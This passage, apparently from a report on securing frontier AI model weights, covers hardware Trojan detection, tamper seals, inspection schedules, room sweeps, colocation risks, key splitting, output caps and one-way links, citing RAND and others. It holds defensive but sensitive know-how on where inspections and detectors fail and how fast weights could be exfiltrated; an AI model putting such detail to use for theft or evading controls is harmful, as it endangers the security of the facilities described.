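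Thiergart and colleagues also call for testing a sample of accelerators before the company accepts them. The testers check that the host computer can't read the accelerator's memory, that the chip can prove its identity cryptographically, and that it rejects firmware without a valid signature. A design fault would appear in every unit, so a sample is enough to find it.

People dispute whether anyone has planted chips in commercial servers on a large scale. In October 2018, *The Big Hack* in Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had got factories to add tiny chips to server motherboards made by the American company Supermicro, and that almost 30 companies had been affected, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied it. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the denials.

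An outside firm that Supermicro hired tested its motherboards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer account in 2021, which Supermicro also rejected. Nobody has publicly shown one of the chips. The story is poor evidence of how often such attacks happen, but the typewriters and the NSA document show that states have put implants in equipment.

### Changes inside a chip

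A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits. It adds no visible part to the circuit board, so comparing photographs of boards will not reveal it. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes how Endres Puschner and colleagues tested in 2023 whether they could find such changes with an electron microscope. They had the finished chips and the design files. They couldn't alter the chips, so one team member changed the design files afterwards, and the others looked for the differences without knowing what or where they were.

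The team found 37 of the 40 changes, missing three on the 28-nanometre chip and none on the chips made with 90-, 65- and 40-nanometre processes. Its software also wrongly flagged about 500 of more than 1.5 million standard cells, the small blocks of circuitry that carry out logical operations. That is about one cell in 3,000, but only 7% of the flagged cells were real changes. At the same rate, a chip with a billion cells would produce more than 300,000 false alarms. Current AI accelerators also use much finer processes than 28 nanometres.

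The work required several thousand images and complex chemical and mechanical preparation. On the smallest chip, a speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells. The preparation destroys the chip, so the company can't install the one it has examined and has to assume the others are the same. A buyer of accelerators also normally wouldn't have the design files.

Some Trojans are even harder to see because they change how the manufacturer treats the silicon without changing the wiring. Finding them requires images of the contact layer, which cost 16 times as much as images of a metal layer, according to *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015).

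Side-channel analysis leaves the chip intact and looks for a Trojan's effect on measurable behaviour such as power consumption. *Two Countermeasures* puts the smallest detectable Trojan at 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the original design. If that still held for a chip with 100 billion transistors, a Trojan would need at least 10 million transistors to be detectable. Designers can build detection circuits into the chip, but a dishonest factory could modify those as well.

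Chip designers can reduce the opportunity for malicious additions before a chip is manufactured. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (2025) describes a competition in which four teams, totalling 23 designers, tried to fix weaknesses in chip layouts, and three experts acted as the attackers. An AI company that buys finished accelerators has to leave this work to the chip maker. The company's own inspectors can do more good by examining circuit boards, cables and cases.

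### Seals and repeat inspections

Once a server passes inspection, staff seal its case and the door of its rack. A seal can show that somebody has opened the case if an inspector later compares its number and appearance with a photograph, but it does not keep anyone out. Roger Johnston and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory examined more than 200 kinds of seal and found that one person with simple tools could defeat most of them quickly. They argued that many seals would work much better if inspectors knew the likely signs of tampering. The technicians who open the servers should not keep the photographs or spare seals.

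RAND's SL3 benchmark includes frequent sweeps, for example monthly, of the premises for unauthorised devices. At SL5, staff inspect every device on the isolated network frequently, for example weekly, looking for drill holes, bugs, replaced cables and unauthorised additions. The table below gives the average time a planted device would stay in place if somebody installed it at a random moment and each inspection had an independent chance of finding it.

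| Chance of finding the device at each inspection | Weekly inspection | Inspection every 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.5 days | 15 days |
| 50% | 10.5 days | 45 days |
| 10% | 67 days | 285 days |

A weekly inspection that finds one device in ten leaves a device in place longer, on average, than a monthly inspection that finds half. If inspectors don't recognise a kind of device, it will stay in place however often they look.

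Thoroughly inspecting 1,000 servers every week would also take 333 person-hours, or more than eight full-time jobs, if two people spent ten minutes on each server. Opening every case weekly would give a dishonest inspector 52 opportunities a year to plant something. A more practical routine is to check seals, cables and ports from the outside every week, and to open a random selection of cases and any with a damaged seal.

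RAND's other measures would make these inspections easier. At SL4, staff remove cameras, speakers, Wi-Fi modules and antennas where possible, and either remove USB ports or fill them with epoxy. At SL5, disabling such parts in software is no longer enough, so an inspector can treat any working port or radio as suspicious without having to check its configuration.

### Tamper protection in the accelerator

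Confidential computing keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of a processor, so that even the computer's administrator can't read it. Commercial versions do not protect data from an attacker with physical access to the hardware, so a facility that uses them still needs locked racks, seals and supervised repairs.

RAND's SL4 benchmark requires confidential computing that resists physical attacks, once it is available. One of RAND's two SL5 options would keep the weights inside a specialised device with a tamperproof enclosure. RAND specifies Level 6 of FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware, but that standard has only four levels. RAND also recommends asking national security agencies for guidance, which a company would need in order to know what to build.

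Thiergart and colleagues want tamper protection wherever the accelerator has unencrypted sensitive data, including in its compute cores. A chip that detects tampering may erase its sensitive data. They also want chip makers to use anti-tamper measures during design and manufacture, because someone who changes the chip at the factory could bypass all protections added later. AI companies have to request these features before the manufacturer finalises the design, years before delivery.

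Automatic erasure makes false alarms disruptive. If each of 10,000 accelerators wrongly detected tampering once every ten years, the facility would have almost three false alarms a day. Each one could interrupt a training run, and staff would still have to inspect the accelerator as if someone had attacked it. A company should therefore ask the manufacturer for the false alarm rate as well as the kinds of tampering the chip can detect.

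### Repairs and failed drives

Every repair gives somebody a legitimate reason to break a seal. The escort described earlier can watch the technician, but a different staff member should inspect the server afterwards. That person compares the cables and boards with the photographs, records the serial number of each new part, and applies a new seal. If the server goes back to the manufacturer, staff should treat it as a new delivery when it returns.

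A failed drive may still hold readable data. Its control electronics can stop working while its memory chips remain intact, and then staff can't erase it with a software command. If the drive was encrypted from the day it was installed, destroying the key makes the data unreadable. Staff need records showing that encryption was on the whole time, because they can no longer check the setting on the drive itself.

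If a drive has held model weights, it is safer to destroy it as well. Shredders built for hard disks may leave whole memory chips intact, so the NSA requires solid-state storage to be ground into particles no larger than two millimetres. Manufacturers often want failed drives back under warranty, but many sell a service that lets the customer keep them.

If 1% of a facility's 10,000 drives fail each year, staff have about two to dispose of each week. They can keep the failed drives in a locked container and destroy them once a month, with two people checking every serial number against the inventory. A missing drive should start an investigation immediately, even if everyone assumes it was encrypted.

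### Sweeping rooms and listening for radios

A device in a room can be harder to find than one in a server because nobody has a complete list of what should be in the room. In 1945 a group of Soviet children gave the US ambassador in Moscow a carved wooden seal that contained a listening device. It hung in the ambassador's residence until 1952. The device had no battery and transmitted only when Soviet operators directed a radio signal at it, so someone checking for transmissions at any other time would have missed it.

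Inspectors sweep a room by searching the furniture and fittings by eye, measuring radio signals, and using a non-linear junction detector. The detector responds to semiconductors, so it is one of the few instruments that can find a recorder with no radio. It works well in a meeting room with plain furniture and little equipment, but almost everything in a server hall contains semiconductors, so it will go off wherever the inspector points it.

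The ratings below are judgements based on how the methods work, not measured detection rates.

| Method | Device that is transmitting | Device with its radio idle | Recorder with no radio | Use in a server hall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio measurement during a sweep | Good | None | None | Limited by shielded racks |
| Continuous radio monitoring | Good | Good once it transmits | None | Limited by shielded racks |
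| Non-linear junction detector | Good at close range | Good at close range | Good at close range | Poor |
| Search by eye, with reference photographs | Fair | Fair | Fair | Good if cables are tidy |

A two-hour sweep can only pick up what transmits during those two hours. Continuous monitoring uses receivers that stay in the building. Bastille, which sells such a system, says it is purely passive, keeps a list of approved devices and locates any others it detects. These claims do not include a detection rate.

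Receivers can locate a transmitter by comparing its signal's strength or arrival time at different points. Radio waves travel about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a timing error of ten nanoseconds corresponds to a distance error of about three metres. That may be accurate enough to identify the room but not the person. Reflections from metal racks make the calculation less accurate.

In an ordinary office, a monitoring system has to pick out one forbidden phone among hundreds of permitted devices and signals from next door. The task is much simpler in a Red Zone, where the SL5 draft allows no wireless devices and the approved list should be almost empty. Shielding the room also keeps out signals from the street.

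The draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires racks that process protected models to have shielding that weakens signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power. This shielding will probably prevent a receiver in the aisle from detecting a transmitter inside the rack. An accomplice outside won't pick up the signal either while the rack is closed, but staff still have to inspect the inside in case the device stores data or starts transmitting when someone opens the door.

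Someone can plant a device after a clean sweep, so staff should lock the room afterwards and log everyone who enters. A single unauthorised visit, like the one alleged in the OpenAI recorder case, means they have to sweep the room again.

### The Pentagon's order on device detection

The US Department of Defense ordered electronic monitoring of its secure rooms after the Teixeira leak. Lloyd Austin, then Secretary of Defense, sent all department personnel a memorandum on 30 June 2023, according to Joint Base San Antonio, a US military base in Texas. PBS's *Pentagon plans to protect classified information with tighter controls after documents leak* reports that it called for "appropriate electronic device detection systems and mitigation measures" in rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence. The department also had to appoint officers to control top-secret material and do more to stop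 people from removing documents improperly.

The deadline for installing detection and mitigation systems was 30 September 2024. The order covered both these intelligence rooms and facilities for special access programmes, which restrict particular secrets to a small group. The U.S. Navy's *NAVADMIN 169/23* (2023), a message on secure-room policy sent four weeks after the memorandum, cited it as an authority. But in November 2024 the trade magazine Military Embedded Systems was still asking whether facilities were ready. The department does not appear to have published how many rooms complied or what the systems have found.

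A radio monitor to detect phones in the secure room would not have stopped the leak that led to the order, because Teixeira took his photographs at home. The measures on removing documents addressed what he did much more directly. Device detection is still a sensible precaution against someone who brings in a phone, but an AI company should not cite the order as evidence that it works.

### Who rents the next rack

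Inspections become harder when a company doesn't control the building. In colocation, several companies rent space in the same data centre and share its power, cooling and network connections. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) warns that an American AI company could be training a model one rack away from a Chinese tenant that must comply with Beijing's intelligence laws. Colocation accounts for more than 90% of public data centres worldwide and about a fifth of global computing capacity.

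Shah and Feldman are particularly concerned about routine maintenance. Short-term local contractors often replace servers, and a technician or tenant with regular access could plant surveillance equipment nearby or swap in altered parts. Keycards and cameras may not prevent this, because the person is allowed in the building. Shah and Feldman expect tampering to be easier overseas, where American regulators have less influence.

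The article gives no example of a tenant stealing model weights this way, so it shows only that the opportunity exists. The risk also depends on what the tenants share. A locked cage in a shared hall keeps other tenants from touching the company's servers but still allows them to get close, whereas a separate room lets the company control the door and sweep the space.

Under RAND's SL3 benchmark, machines that store weights or their encryption keys can't be shared with other organisations. At SL4, the company's hardware needs at least its own room, away from untrusted devices and from thin walls that border space others use. RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't meet the SL4 requirements, although a more specialised service might.

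In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers verify who uses their servers to train AI models. In January 2025 it issued a rule that restricted where companies could store weights and required them to use separate servers. Shah and Feldman describe both efforts as effectively dead. In early 2026 the Trump administration also shelved a draft measure restricting the sale of Chinese equipment for US data centres. Shah and Feldman want baseline standards for entry, personnel screening and incoming hardware, but acknowledge that these would not eliminate the risks of colocation.

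A company that rents space for its servers can ask for some protections in the lease, such as its own room and loading area, a list of the other tenants, advance notice of new ones, and the right to inspect the spaces above, below and beside its servers. It should also have its own staff receive deliveries and escort the landlord's technicians. Landlords rarely advertise who else is on the floor, and with vacancy rates close to zero they can easily find a tenant who asks for less. A company that needs these terms has to negotiate them before it signs the lease, while it can still choose another building.

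## Limiting what a missed device can do

Even a company with its own building, good detectors and weekly inspections should expect some prohibited devices to get through. But a thief with a memory card also has to copy the data onto it. The chance of a successful theft is roughly the chance of copying the data multiplied by the chance that guards miss the card at the exit.

In an example with invented figures, guards miss 70% of memory cards and anyone in the server hall can fill one with data, so a thief succeeds 70% of the time. If changes to the servers cut the chance of filling a card to 5%, the thief succeeds 3.5% of the time, with no change to the search. Guards would have to find 96.5% of cards to get the same result by searching alone.

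### Ports and radios

A thief can't copy data to a smuggled memory card without somewhere to plug it in. RAND's SL4 benchmark calls for removing or blocking USB ports and turning off autorun, the feature that starts a program when someone connects a drive. Devices can also bring attacks in. RAND cites a survey by the security company ESET of 17 families of malicious software that used USB devices to reach isolated networks over 15 years. Almost half exploited a software flaw to start as soon as someone inserted the device. A settings change such as turning off autorun may not stop these attacks, so removing the port is safer.

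Thiergart and colleagues apply the same approach to whole rooms. All equipment in a Red Zone uses cables, and staff physically remove or disable its radios. The draft also bans cameras, microphones and video conferencing there, so researchers have to leave the zone for video calls.

Even after the radios are removed, computer cables, memory and speakers can still transmit data. Researchers have demonstrated this, but usually at very low speeds. At an illustrative 1,000 bits per second, the 1.05 TB model from the earlier example would take about 266 years to leak, while a 256-bit encryption key would take about a quarter of a second. RAND reports that many people consider it infeasible to leak a full set of weights this way, but warns that a thief could steal a key.

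Missing ports make repairs harder, and an attacker can exploit that. RAND describes attackers who disrupt an important service in the hope that staff will connect a debugging device to the isolated network. Its SL5 benchmark forbids connecting such a device, even when the system is down. Keeping spare servers makes this rule easier to follow, because technicians can replace a broken machine instead of debugging it in place.

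### Encrypted weights and split keys

Encryption protects the data on a drive removed from a server. RAND's benchmarks require at least 128-bit encryption of the weights at SL1 and 256-bit encryption at SL2, with the keys in a key management system. At a billion billion guesses per second, trying half the possible 256-bit keys would take more than 10⁵¹ years. A thief will therefore look for the key, or for a machine that has already decrypted the weights.

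Some machines have to hold decrypted weights because a model can't run on encrypted ones. Homomorphic encryption would let a computer calculate with data without decrypting it, but Anthropic says in a paper on confidential inference that it is not yet usable at the scale and performance AI needs. Confidential computing limits the exposure of decrypted weights to part of the processor, but current versions do not resist physical attacks.

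One of RAND's SL5 options uses a specialised device that resembles a hardware security module (HSM), which uses a secret key without ever revealing it. An HSM for AI would hold the model's weights and could run or fine-tune the model, but could not output the weights. RAND considers this far more robust than its other approaches, partly because similar devices already protect the keys that websites' security certificates depend on. In 2024, RAND knew of no such device for AI and had not settled how the devices would share weights during training.

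A company can also split a key so that no single person can use it. In a scheme the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key *K* is the value at *x* = 0 of a line, *f*(*x*) = *K* + *ax*, where *a* is random and the arithmetic wraps around at a large prime. Each person receives one other point on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key.

For example, with a prime of 17, a key of 5 and *a* = 3, the first three people receive 8, 11 and 14. The first two people can subtract 8 from 11 to get *a* = 3, then subtract 3 from 8 to recover the key. The first person alone knows only that *K* and *a* add up to 8, and every value of *K* remains possible because the arithmetic wraps around at 17. Real keys are far larger, but the method is the same. Adding a term in *x*² would mean that three people are needed to recover the key.

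The number of shares also affects the risk of losing the key. RAND's SL5 benchmark allows no recovery system, so losing the key means losing the data. Suppose each holder has a 5% chance of losing their share in a year.

| Arrangement | Chance of losing the key in a year | Groups that could collude |
|---|---|---|
| Two shares, both needed | 9.8% | 1 pair |
| Five shares, any two needed | 0.003% | 10 pairs |
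| Five shares, any three needed | 0.12% | 10 groups of three |

Requiring three of five shares is a reasonable compromise for a key that staff rarely use. An exit search can't stop someone from memorising a share, but one share alone is useless. The holders should combine their shares only inside hardware that never displays the result, because anyone who saw the whole key could copy it.

### Two approvals and a waiting period

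A thief doesn't need the decryption key if their login lets them make a readable copy of the weights. RAND's SL3 benchmark requires several people to approve each full copy, sets the number of copies in advance, and keeps every copy under the same access controls. It allows up to 20 people to make copies, up to 50 to work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and up to 100 to run their own code through an interface with limited output.

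The approval system must not have a bypass. Some software lets an administrator force a change through, or lets someone open a file without using the approval tool. RAND is particularly concerned about emergency accounts that can access every key, because some belong to legal or administrative staff with little technical training.

SL4 also requires a delay, for example 24 hours, before changes to the code that controls access to the weights take effect. Without this delay, an attacker who had taken over two employees' computers could propose a malicious change from one and approve it from the other overnight. The delay gives other people time to notice and block the change.

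These controls don't protect copies that the security team doesn't know about. Training produces checkpoints, which are saved versions of an unfinished model, and researchers sometimes keep a temporary copy longer than they intended. The weights on researchers' laptops that Thiergart described in 2025 would be outside every control in the server hall. RAND's SL2 benchmark therefore requires the company either to prevent unauthorised copies or to search its network for them regularly.

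### Restricting code near the weights

Someone who can run any program on a machine that holds the weights can write one that copies them, so RAND wants most researchers to use reviewed functions instead. For example, a researcher can fine-tune a model by passing data forward through it and corrections back, without reading the weights.

Reviewers have to consider what a function can do when someone runs it many times. A function that returns a single weight could be called in a loop to collect them all. Popular machine-learning platforms are harder to review because they depend on many outside packages, and RAND doubts that they would pass a strict SL4 review without a lot of work.

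Thiergart and colleagues put the machines with direct access to the weights in Weight Enclaves, isolated parts of the protected network. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run there, and nobody may write and run code interactively. Researchers can experiment more freely on the rest of the protected network. AI models may write and run experiments there too, in confined environments with limited privileges.

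Even with signing, someone who controls the host computer could combine approved operations in an order that leaks data. The draft suggests two remedies. The accelerator's firmware could accept only approved sequences of operations, or developers could merge several operations into one larger unit and check that it leaks nothing. Thiergart and colleagues have not established whether either remedy is practical for training and for research into how models work internally.

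### Capping what leaves

Because all these controls can fail, RAND and Thiergart et al. also limit how much data can leave. An attacker who takes over an administrator's account can easily change a software limit, but a hardware limit, such as a low-bandwidth cable, stays in place until someone physically replaces it. Inspectors can check for that.

The example model contains 8.4 trillion bits. Sending it at one megabit per second (Mbit/s) would take 8.4 million seconds, or about 97 days. RAND's stricter SL5 benchmark allows at most 50 GB a month to leave a completely isolated network by all routes combined. At that rate, which averages about 0.15 Mbit/s, sending the same model would take 21 months.

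| Limit | Output per month | Time to send 1.05 TB | Time to send a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Mbit/s link | 324 GB | 97 days | 10 days |
| SL5: 50 GB a month by all routes | 50 GB | 21 months | 2.1 months |
| SL4: for example, 5% of the weights a year | 4.4 GB | 20 years | 2 years |
| SL3 example: 400 KB an hour | 0.3 GB | 300 years | 30 years |

The last column matters because a thief may not need every bit. RAND advises companies to assume that a thief could use a version with only four bits per weight, which halves the size of this model. Many models are also made up of partly separate "experts", and a quarter of the weights might be enough for dangerous capabilities. Together, these two reductions would leave a target an eighth of the original size. RAND suggests planning for a tenth or less, which shortens the 21 months to about nine weeks.

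The SL4 limit still applies at SL5, because each level includes all the controls below it. The SL4 limit covers continuous connections such as network links, while the 50 GB limit also counts drives, discs and paper. A company that followed RAND's advice would calculate the 5% from the reduced size of the model. It would allow only about 5 GB a year over the network, so a thief would need 20 years to take even the reduced model that way.

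RAND's SL3 examples are less consistent. RAND proposes limiting output to less than 1% of the weights a year, but also suggests a quota of 1 GB a month for each approved researcher and a cap on the number of accounts, for example 50. One researcher would need more than 87 years to remove the example model, but all 50 accounts together could remove 600 GB a year, or 57% of it. An attacker who controlled many accounts could exploit this, so the company also needs to limit the total output.

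A cap also makes imperfect inspections more useful. Suppose a planted device sends out weights continuously and each weekly inspection has an independent 10% chance of finding it. Over 97 days, or about 14 inspections, the device has a 23% chance of going undetected. Over 21 months, that chance falls below one in 10,000. If a tenth of the weights is enough, the thief needs only nine weeks, and the chance rises to 39%. Even if an inspection eventually finds the device, the thief keeps whatever weights it has already sent.

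RAND applies the same idea to objects that people carry. At SL5, any medium that takes approved data out of the isolated network must hold no more than 1% of the full weights, or 10.5 GB for this model. RAND suggests optical discs. A standard single-layer DVD holds 4.7 GB, so a thief would need 224 to carry the whole model, and the monthly limit allows only ten full discs. Guards can easily count ten discs, and staff can destroy them after use.

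### What fits under the cap

A cap limits how much data can leave, regardless of its value. Most of the other assets a facility protects are so small that no practical cap would delay their removal much.

| Data | Size | Time at 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| 256-bit key | 32 bytes | Less than a millisecond |
| 50,000 lines of code | 2 MB | 16 seconds |
| One hour of speech | 14 MB | Under 2 minutes |
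| Model with 10 billion parameters, at one byte each | 10 GB | 22 hours |
| 800,000 model answers of 20 KB each | 16 GB | 36 hours |

A hidden recorder may not use the company's network, in which case the cap has no effect on it. Neither the cap nor the search covers a researcher who discusses a training method from home. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that protecting know-how against highly capable states could require restrictions on remote work.

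Output caps also protect small models less well. RAND and Thiergart et al. both assume that the weights are much larger than the outputs a company needs to send. If a 10-billion-parameter model became dangerous enough to protect, a thief could remove its weights within six days under the 50 GB monthly limit. RAND acknowledges that capping output may no longer be workable in that case.

A competitor can also use a model's answers to train an imitation, a process called distillation. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported improving several smaller models by training them on about 800,000 examples prepared with its R1 model. If each example were 20 KB, they would total 16 GB, less than a third of the monthly SL5 allowance. The imitation would probably be weaker than the original, but making it would cost far less than training a frontier model from scratch.

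The best defence against distillation is to monitor what each user asks the model. RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for monitoring unusual volumes and patterns of questions across all users, since a thief may spread the questions over many accounts. The company can block suspicious questions and suspend the accounts. An HSM wouldn't help, because a distiller uses the model in the way the device allows.

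### Drives that are allowed to leave

The hardware limit on how fast data can leave each Weight Enclave is meant to work even if nobody notices an attempted theft. Thiergart and colleagues have not set a rate for it, but they suggest ways to send less data, such as removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers or combining results before sending them.

Some legitimate transfers would exceed any cap low enough to be useful, so the draft calls for sending them on encrypted drives. It also requires each enclave to stay within one building and forbids direct network connections between enclaves, so training a model across two sites would depend on shipping drives. Thiergart and colleagues give the speculative example of sites that exchange training updates by drive once a day.

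For the example model, a full set of updates at two bytes per parameter would be 2.1 TB. Two sites exchanging one set a day in each direction would send 730 shipments a year, each larger than the stored model. Every shipment would pass one checkpoint when it leaves and another when it arrives, for a total of 1,460 checks a year.

These shipments conflict with RAND's 2024 benchmark. A single shipment would be 42 times RAND's monthly limit, on a drive 200 times larger than its limit for carriers. RAND makes an exception only for weights inside an HSM-like device. The draft calls for "appropriate physical safeguards" without specifying them, so a company that chooses this option has to write its own custody rules.

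The most useful rule is that nobody may carry an authorised drive in a pocket or bag. Staff can instead pass these drives through a separate hatch in sealed, numbered containers. Guards in the search lane can then treat every drive they find on a person as prohibited, without checking it against the day's shipments.

One pair of employees should prepare a shipment of drives and another pair should carry it. The sending site encrypts each drive with a new key that only hardware at the receiving site can use, so the couriers never have the key. Written releases and numbered seals work as they do for other hardware, but guards never connect the drive to a computer. The receiving site confirms arrival by a deadline. A late drive should lead to an investigation even though its contents are encrypted, because a thief could keep a copy and look for the key later. Both sites should destroy the key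 once the transfer is complete.

Incoming drives need their own check because they can carry malicious code. The receiving site should verify a digital signature on an isolated machine before loading any data. It should also count blank drives, or an employee could fill a spare one during a legitimate transfer.

### Inference centres with one-way links

A company can avoid much of this traffic at a site that only runs finished models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities for inference, which means running a trained model to produce answers. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, links whose hardware allows data to travel in only one direction. A typical diode has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a sensor at the other, with no path back.

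An inference centre has to receive questions and return answers, so it needs a path in each direction. Separating the two paths makes it harder for an attacker to hold the two-way exchange that many network attacks depend on. But a diode does not by itself limit how many answers leave. The design therefore also uses formal methods, which mathematically prove that a component or communication protocol follows its specification. This is easier when a component does very little, so RAND limits each one to the functions it needs.

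The software in these centres stays fixed, and few people may enter. That suits running a finished model much better than research, where people change code every day. With only a few entries for repairs, guards could spend 15 minutes on each person instead of 15 seconds. Searching ten people in a day would take two and a half hours.

In 2024, RAND considered SL5 out of reach. It now says that companies can build these centres with proven technology, but only for a narrower purpose than the SL5 draft covers. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted access make it unsuitable for general use. It recommends detailed design and prototyping next, so the security claims still need testing in a real building.

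### The dispute over rate limits

The experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 report had a "heated debate" about limiting output. Some thought it would be extremely useful for preventing theft and would barely affect legitimate work. Others thought it would be ineffective and would severely harm that work.

Both sides can be right about different systems. A research group that mostly needs summaries and charts can work with a small output allowance. But a public service that sends a billion 2 KB answers a day (invented figures) sends out 2 TB daily, almost twice the size of the example model. If its annual output were limited to 5% of the size of the weights, it could send only about 72,000 answers a day. For such a service, an HSM and limits on individual users are more promising than a cap on total output.

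A cap also works only if data can't go around it. Many government networks that hold secret information regularly run software that tries to contact the internet, to test whether the network is isolated. One expert told RAND that unintended communications occurred about 300 times a year on such networks, but RAND does not specify whether the figure is per network or how much data escaped. An accidental connection at one gigabit per second could carry the whole example model in 2.3 hours.

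A company with a capped link should therefore run the same kind of test. RAND includes this test at SL4, along with a team that starts from the server holding the weights and tries to get information out. Thiergart and colleagues also require such tests but let each company choose how often to run them. Continuous automated tests make sense because a monthly test could miss a connection that lasts an afternoon.

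### Caps or more searching

Caps delay fewer people than searches do, but for much longer. In the earlier example, 300 people arriving together at a shift change spent a total of about 63 working hours in the entry queue. A cap would not delay most of them, but a researcher who needs to export 20 GB of measurements from inside a model would wait 44 hours at 1 Mbit/s and use 40% of the whole site's monthly allowance under RAND's SL5 limit.

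The expenses also come at different times. More searching means paying guards on every shift for as long as the facility operates. Removing ports and installing a slow link are mostly upfront expenses, but the company then pays engineers to rewrite tools, review code and process less data outside the enclave. RAND's experts disagreed most about measures like these, which reduce productivity and make collaboration harder.

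| Measure | Who waits | Time to introduce (rough judgement) |
|---|---|---|
| More searching | Everyone at the door | Months, if there is space |
| Removing ports | Technicians during repairs | Weeks to months |
| Two approvals for copying | The few people who copy weights | Weeks to months |
| Signed code only | Researchers who change code | Many months |
| Hardware cap | Researchers who export data | Months, longer if tools need redesign |
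| Secure accelerators or HSMs | Mostly development teams | Years |

A company should usually remove ports from the machines in a server hall and require two approvals for copying before it buys a more sensitive body scanner. Those measures work against a memory card even if screening misses it, and they affect few people. In a meeting room, the money is better spent on a device check at the door, because a recorder works without a port or a copy of the weights.
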